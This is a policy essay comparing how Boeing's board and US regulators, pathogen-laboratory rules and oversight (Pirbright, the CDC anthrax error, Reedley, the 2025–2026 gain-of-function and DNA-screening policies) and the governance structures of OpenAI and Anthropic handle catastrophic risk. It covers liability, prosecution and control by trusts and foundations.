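### What Boeing's directors did not ask

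In September 2021, Zurn allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' detailed allegations as true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. But the allegations drew on Boeing's own minutes and emails.

Boeing's board had five committees, and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, mostly financial, and never discussed the safety of the MAX while Boeing was developing it. Employees could raise concerns with an internal safety review board, which had no link to the directors. Three people who were present when the directors approved the MAX in 2011 said that nobody asked whether the larger engines would affect safety.

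The board's oversight changed little after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the directors about it and told them the fleet was safe. Their first call about the crash was optional. At the two-day board meeting in December 2018, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and five more for eight business issues, including delays in MAX deliveries. In February 2019, about two weeks before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

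Five days after that crash, a director named Arthur Collins proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, board meetings had begun with product safety before anyone mentioned money. Zurn treated the emails as evidence that the directors had known what they should be doing. That made the case against them much stronger, but it could also lead directors to avoid putting such concerns in writing.

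In April 2019 the board spent more than two hours on the MAX and set up a committee on aircraft safety. Only one director attended more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions.

It's hard to know whether a better board would have caught the fault before the first crash. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX told House investigators that he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly, so a truthful report from him might have contained nothing alarming. The case against the directors is much stronger for the months between the crashes. By then Boeing and the FAA had each analyzed the risk and found it unacceptable, and the press was asking about MCAS. If the directors had demanded Boeing's analysis, they could have grounded the aircraft.

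### Whose losses the suit recovered

The directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the claim belonged to the company, and bereaved families received none of it.

The $237.5 million settlement also recovered only about 1 percent of the company's losses, which Boeing put in 2020 at $20 billion plus more than $2.5 billion for litigation. Even a complete victory could fall far short of the harm done by a catastrophic technology. If a $10 billion company caused a trillion-dollar accident, shareholders could claim at most roughly $10 billion from the directors on its behalf.

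Families sued Boeing directly, and most settled. In the third trial over the Ethiopian crash, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. At that rate, the 346 deaths in both crashes would cost about $10 billion. Boeing had revenue of $101 billion in 2018 and could survive that, so it was not judgment-proof.

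Liability failed to prevent the crashes for a different reason. Boeing's analysts considered a dangerous MCAS failure almost inconceivable, so the expected cost of a crash seemed tiny compared with the discount Boeing would certainly owe Southwest if pilots needed simulator training. TEPCO had similarly underestimated the risk of a tsunami.

Shareholders have also sued over what Boeing told investors about safety before a panel blew off a MAX in January 2024. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not continue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). Shareholders with small stakes will find it much harder to sue alone.

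### The prosecution

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.513 billion and met other conditions. Only $243.6 million of this was a penalty, while $1.77 billion went to Boeing's airline customers for their losses and $500 million to the families of the crash victims.

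Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. In 2016, after seeing MCAS misbehave in a simulator, he texted a colleague that he had "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because of its process for choosing an outside monitor. In 2025 the government decided not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor disagreed with that decision but dismissed the case that November at the government's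 request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

The threat of prosecution got more money for the families than the suit against the directors did. But the threat looks like a weak deterrent, since Boeing avoided a conviction even after prosecutors said it had broken its promises.

### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024, two days before the original agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. Someone had put the panel back without its four bolts. More than a dozen lawsuits are under way, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

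The FAA itself had cleared this aircraft for delivery a few months earlier, because it had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. Moving the final check from Boeing to the FAA did not help, because a cabin wall already covered the place where the bolts should have been.

The FAA then put more pressure on Boeing by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap made poor quality expensive immediately, without anyone having to win a lawsuit. The FAA has since raised the limit in steps to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

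In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors had issued them in alternate weeks since September 2025, and the FAA said their findings were similar. This is decent evidence that Boeing's staff can do the job, but they knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own.

The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production. That is sensible, since the bolts went missing during production. The change covers finished aircraft, and approving a new design is still slow. Boeing launched the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, in 2017. Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that the company held its final meeting with the FAA before approval only in late 2026.

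## Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

No American agency licenses every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, whereas a new airliner design needs the FAA's approval and a reactor needs a licence from the NRC. Laboratories instead face several overlapping sets of rules, which apply depending on who pays for the work, which organism it involves and what the researchers plan to do with it. A company that spends only its own money can fall outside most of these rules.

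### Which laboratories the rules cover

Laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for organisms, such as tuberculosis bacteria, that can cause serious disease if inhaled. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola, and staff there usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

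The biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that two federal agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first published in 1984. The NIH funds much of the country's medical research. The manual is guidance, and laboratories have to follow it only if a grant, a contract or a regulation requires them to.

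The NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976, have more force. They cover experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. An institution that receives NIH money for such research must follow them in all of it, including projects with other funding. It must also have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside, to review the experiments. But the NIH enforces the Guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, so it cannot enforce them against a company that takes none. A few cities have their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated this work at both universities and companies since 1977.

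The select agent programme applies regardless of who funds the work. Congress created it after an Ohio man with white supremacist links bought plague bacteria by post in 1995, and tightened it after the anthrax letters of 2001. Anyone who holds one of about 60 listed pathogens and toxins must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, and about 230 organisations are registered. Staff need an FBI background check, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. This is the closest thing in the field to a nuclear licence, but it does not cover unlisted pathogens such as tuberculosis bacteria and HIV.

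Another set of policies covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The first came in 2012, after two NIH-funded teams had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The policies worked mainly through conditions on federal funding. In 2022 Boston University drew criticism for running an experiment on a modified COVID-19 virus without NIH review. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and so did not have to ask the NIH to review it. Its own committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

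If investors fund a start-up to study an unlisted pathogen in a rented unit, workplace safety law requires the company to protect its staff, and it needs a permit to import infectious material. In most places, though, nobody outside the company has to approve its experiments or even know that it exists. *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites a finding by Congress's auditors that this gap extends to privately funded work on enhancing potential pandemic pathogens, as long as they are not select agents.

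### How often things go wrong

The microbiologist Robert Pike counted 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, of which 168 were fatal. In a 2024 review, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found only 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 pathogen escapes in reports from 2000 to 2021. Laboratories have probably become much safer, but these counts can't show by how much, because they depend on what people chose to report and nobody knows how many people were doing the work.

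Select agent laboratories have better data because the law requires them to report incidents. Between 2004 and 2010 they reported 639 possible releases and 11 infections. About 10,000 people had access to the agents each year, which works out to roughly one infection per 6,400 person-years of work. None of the 11 people died or infected anyone else.

For a laboratory infection to start a pandemic, the infected worker would have to pass on a pathogen that spreads easily, and estimates of that risk vary widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on highly transmissible, virulent flu has a 0.2 percent chance of an infection each year, and that an infection would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a yearly pandemic risk of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory.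 A pandemic could kill millions of people, so they calculated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu experiments, replied that these rates came from laboratories with weaker precautions than his own. After allowing for his laboratory's safeguards, he estimated that an infection would spread beyond it less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier has a point about the rates, but multiplying the probabilities of failure together assumes that the safeguards fail independently, as backup generators at nuclear plants are supposed to but may not. No insurer could set a premium from estimates this far apart. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies an average of 2,000 deaths a year for each laboratory, while Fouchier's implies practically none.

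### Pirbright and the CDC

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright, where the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a vaccine company, both worked with the virus. The strain on the farm was an old laboratory strain that both used. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's ageing drains into the soil, and that vehicles had carried it out on their wheels. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government £47 million and the livestock industry an estimated £100 million.

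People at Pirbright had known for years that the high-containment laboratory's drains needed work, but the institute, Merial and the agriculture department had not agreed on who would pay. Each could treat the repair as someone else's bill. The department also both licensed the site and was one of the institute's main customers. Britain later moved the regulation of such laboratories to its workplace safety agency.

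The CDC helps write the American biosafety manual and run the select agent programme, but it broke its own rules in June 2014. One of its high-security laboratories in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to laboratories with weaker precautions without making sure the bacteria were dead. Staff discovered the mistake by chance about a week later. The CDC announced that about 75 employees might have been exposed, though none became ill. Its investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed.

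The same investigation found that a CDC flu laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample with a dangerous bird flu strain earlier that year and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. The recipients reported the problem in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear of it until July. Boeing's directors were similarly slow to learn about MCAS, but the CDC had no shareholders or sales targets that could explain the delay.

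### Committees and missing reports

Institutional biosafety committees have the same weakness as the Boeing employees who represent the FAA, because most members work for the institution whose experiments they judge, often alongside the people who proposed them. But they also know the work better than outsiders would and can visit the laboratory at short notice. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that many had rarely met or had no record of a real review. Since June 2025 the NIH has required committees to post their minutes online, which at least makes inactive committees easier to identify.

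Compulsory reporting also misses some incidents. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not tell the CDC. The CDC found out only in 2007, after an activist at the Sunshine Project obtained the university's records through a records request. The CDC suspended all the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. A fine that large encourages laboratories to report incidents if they are likely to be caught hiding them, but the records request that exposed Texas A&M would not work on a private company. The United States also has no national system for laboratories like the one pilots use to report incidents confidentially to NASA.

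### Why liability hardly figures

Some farmers lost a lawsuit over the Pirbright outbreak even though genetic evidence traced it to the site. Their animals never caught the disease, but they lost money because the government restricted the movement of livestock, so they sued the institute, Merial and the agriculture department. A High Court judge threw out the claims in 2009 because the losses were purely economic, and victims generally cannot recover such losses, as Armour and Gordon noted. The judge followed a 1965 ruling against cattle auctioneers, who had sued over a suspected earlier escape from Pirbright and lost for the same reason.

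Victims of human outbreaks often cannot identify anyone to sue. A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from the early 1950s, so many experts suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has shown which. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. Missouri sued China over the pandemic and won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, but only for hoarding protective equipment. An appeals court had already ruled out the claims about the outbreak's origin because foreign governments are largely immune from such suits.

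A company that is clearly responsible for a leak may still pay very little compensation. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released brucellosis bacteria in its exhaust, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. The company put an initial 10 million yuan into a compensation fund, or around $150 for each person who tested positive.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of pathogens. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials searched the building with a warrant in March 2023.

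The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was wanted in Canada and used a false name. His company had bought pathogens from reputable American suppliers, and the committee noted that no rule required those suppliers to check who he was, because the organisms were not select agents. The committee described the company and its successor as little more than a corporate filing and a website, and board oversight is no safeguard in such a business.

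The CDC saw no evidence of select agents, but it had relied on the labels and refused to test any samples. The committee called this "baffling". Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the criticism.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, none of them for keeping pathogens. He had sold more than a million faulty COVID tests for nearly $4 million and lied to the Food and Drug Administration, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that his lawyers then asked for a new trial and that the judge postponed sentencing to 14 December.

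The prosecutors also say that federal agencies concluded that the mice and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to manufacture the tests and posed no risk to humans. This account is much less alarming than the House committee's, and it is consistent with the fraud. But it is less reassuring because nobody tested the vials before officials destroyed them.

A lawsuit had exposed the pathogens before Harper saw the hose. In mid-2022 a customer sued Zhu's company and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno, which found pathogens in juice and soda containers in the refrigerators. But the suit was over bad tests, and Zhu responded by moving to Reedley and changing the company's name.

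In January 2026 the FBI traced items from Zhu's businesses to a house in Las Vegas, and officers searched it at the end of the month. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), says that they recovered 1,266 samples and that the FBI's laboratory tested 15 of them. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of the items were consistent with components for test kits, that the samples included old flu strains, and that the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. The SNCTC presentation lists among its lessons the lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such places, a gap that remained three years after Reedley.

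### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

The government had planned to tighten its review of risky experiments on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for the new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules. In *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), or Executive Order 14292, he also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and could seriously damage society. Officials took 441 days to write a new research policy, which the order required within 120 days, and 549 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders, which it required within 90.

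Meanwhile, researchers worked under the suspension. In June 2025 the NIH gave institutions 12 days to review all their projects (Elliott, 2025). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Unlike earlier policy, it does not depend on a list of pathogens. If an experiment might qualify, the researcher and a committee at the institution must assess its risks and benefits, and then a single government panel of outside experts and officials advises the funding agency. Previously, the funding agencies largely ran such reviews themselves. Researchers first decide whether their own work might qualify, but the panel can audit up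 to a quarter of the cases in which they said no. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy also introduces liability indirectly, by requiring institutions to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This is the language of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for its money. A whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what is recovered. Such a suit would not require an outbreak or proof of where one started.

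All this still depends on federal funding. Institutions that receive it must also report risky projects funded by others, but the policy only "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight at laboratories without it. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days and a proposal for any legislation it needed, but the July 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group.

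Many researchers think the policy goes too far where it does apply. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that investing in safe facilities and training would be better than risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious diseases. Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

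The policy's text supports Lipsitch's view. It prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes but allows research that "could potentially" lead to them, after review. A footnote adds that the benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed too. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which category the same vaccine study belongs in. The policy is also inconsistent about deadlines, giving agencies 180 days to issue their guidance on one page and 120 days on another.

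Some evidence suggests that heavy rules slow research. Beatrice Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that after the select agent rules tightened, scientists published between a fifth and half as many papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of funding as before. Part of that drop may reflect a sudden increase in funding that had to pay for new buildings before it produced any papers. The claim that rules drive work elsewhere is harder to support. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated genetic research for almost fifty years and has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world. But Cambridge's rules included a way for companies to get permission, whereas a funding ban gives a determined researcher a reason to find a private sponsor or a foreign laboratory, where American reviewers can see less of the work.

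### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised suppliers. When suppliers screen orders, they check who the customer is and whether the sequence looks dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden, which the May 2025 order suspended. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House whether a replacement existed.

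A US policy issued on 5 November will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that screen their customers and orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, links the policy to growing concern that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to create, a risk for which some AI developers have set their own thresholds. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make the system work, has much to do quickly and no certainty of funding.

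The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all customers once they have to screen federally funded ones. That seems plausible for large suppliers, since running two systems is inconvenient. A small supplier could still specialise in customers who want to avoid screening. Hopkins (2026) observes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such competition helps explain why the industry itself supports a legal requirement.

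Only Congress can extend the requirement to all customers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, co-sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by suppliers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill would have made little difference in Reedley, because Zhu's company bought its pathogens ready-made.

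## OpenAI and Anthropic: boards meant to put safety before profit

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many privately funded laboratories, could start work without outside permission. The founders of both companies thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that ordinary shareholders would want to take too many risks with it. They therefore gave power to mission guardians, people who are not chosen by investors and can overrule them for the sake of the company's stated mission. At OpenAI the guardians are the directors of a charity, and at Anthropic they are the trustees of a trust.

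### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computers than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and grant stakes to employees, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and supplied much of the computing power but had no seat on the board.

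On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

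When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the mission. The nonprofit's duty was to humanity, so she had a point in principle, but a collapse would have moved most of the researchers to Microsoft, which had no board charged with protecting such a mission. Altman returned on 21 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

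### What part safety played

People still disagree about whether the directors acted out of concern for safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. A law firm did the review for the new board, which published only a summary. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days after the dismissal, also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. But the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the reasons were apparently in part related to safety.

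These accounts can be reconciled. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In one example reported by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Directors who can't believe the chief executive may conclude that they can't supervise safety, even if they don't object to any particular model. Unlike Boeing's directors, who knew too little about MCAS because they didn't ask, OpenAI's directors asked but came to distrust the answers.

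### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The plan needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge and completed the restructuring that October.

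The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Stokel-Walker, it owns 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can appoint and remove all its directors. Fried and Reiter add that the foundation can veto major transactions.

The attorneys general also obtained terms on safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against investors' financial interests as other public benefit corporations do. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release each model without needing the committee's approval, but the committee can then intervene.

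The foundation and the company share most of their directors, which is an obvious weakness. When Fried and Reiter wrote, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. The other directors would have to use the foundation's powers against a company they also direct. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

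Outsiders can't tell how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

### Anthropic's Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, in 2021. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original design, the trustees held a special class of shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

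The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

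The trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors against it or replace them, but they could not stop the release themselves. It is also unclear whether the board would make that decision. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that such decisions go to the board.

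The trustees have also been slow to appoint directors, which is their main power. They filled their fourth seat in April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. A month later Jay Kreps, another of their directors, resigned, and they had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust was created to control the board, but for at least four months it had only three directors there, the same number as the shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

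### What the share offering changed

Anthropic completed its share offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The new shareholders got very little control in return. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

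| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
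| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most questions put to shareholders. The founders therefore win every such vote if they agree, and any four of the seven can decide how their single Class F share votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven left in it for 90 days.

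After that, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. A hostile investor would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees will probably gain power as the founders leave.

For now, though, the founders and the trustees can block each other in some respects. The Trust's directors could in principle outvote the Amodeis, who sit on the board as chief executive and president, and dismiss them. But the directors could not complete a merger the founders opposed, because shareholders would have to approve it.

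### Can investors still end the Trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment and that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the percentages. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before the share offering, call this a "kill switch" that stockholders could use to end the Trust and remove its directors.

Later accounts differ on whether the Trust can be overruled. A writer using the name loops examined the charter that was in force in October 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Shareholders could turn the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. Any power for shareholders to override the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus that Anthropic filed later that month and concluded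 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them.

All three accounts could be right, since they concern different documents at different times, but they leave unclear whether outside investors can still end the Trust. If that takes a supermajority of the general vote, investors can no longer do it alone, because the Class A shares never have more than 49.9 percent of that vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the stock but have no general votes. If each class of shares votes separately, investors might still have a say, but they probably couldn't end the Trust alone.

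On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff could overrule the trustees. This matters for safety because the founders and staff run the company that the trustees are supposed to watch.

### Guardians who do too little

Hart and Zingales introduced the idea of amoral drift in 2017 to explain why publicly traded companies tend to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its mission offers $110. Each shareholder would give up $15 a share to save the mission, so any of them would refuse the offer if they could decide for everybody. But a shareholder with one share in a million has almost no effect on the outcome, and so takes the extra $10. The company loses a mission that its shareholders valued more than the money. Directors who expect such a bid may drop the mission first, to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

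Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a mission with unequal voting rights or a board like a charity's. Anthropic now has a version of both. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not choose any director the founders opposed.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that protection of this kind is aimed at the wrong people, because the real threat comes from what it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees, suppliers and others who are not traditional shareholders but have a large stake in the company's future profits. AI developers depend on a small number of skilled researchers and on the few companies that can provide enough computing power. Both groups can influence a developer without votes, since the researchers can leave and the suppliers can withhold computing power.

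The 2023 crisis fits this argument well. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and the employees had no vote, but together they reversed the board's decision in five days. The employees' motives are harder to establish, because they stood to make money from the share sale, but many also admired Altman, and the directors had given them no reason to accept his dismissal. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, fewer might have signed the letter. Even then, too few would probably have stayed loyal to the board to make Microsoft's offer irrelevant.

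At Anthropic the superstakeholders are larger and more closely tied to the company. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

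Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. A company with such bills can't easily stop selling its best product for long. But the offering raised about $117 billion, and by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic already had $131 billion. Together these sums would cover that year's bills more than three times over, so the company could afford a pause of some months if its leaders wanted one.

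Whether they would want one depends partly on their finances. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their profit motive, but they may still want more money to give away.

Who the guardians are may also matter as much as their powers. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen have similar backgrounds. Besides Narasimhan, they include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at questioning management, which Boeing's board did too little of. But executives will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a test result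 is alarming.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too weak, but they worry mainly that guardians who answer to nobody may act rashly, harm investors and defeat their own purpose. They find only one company before OpenAI and Anthropic that had such guardians, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who choose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they thought sales there were inconsistent with the mission. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court.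 The directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted, as in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories.

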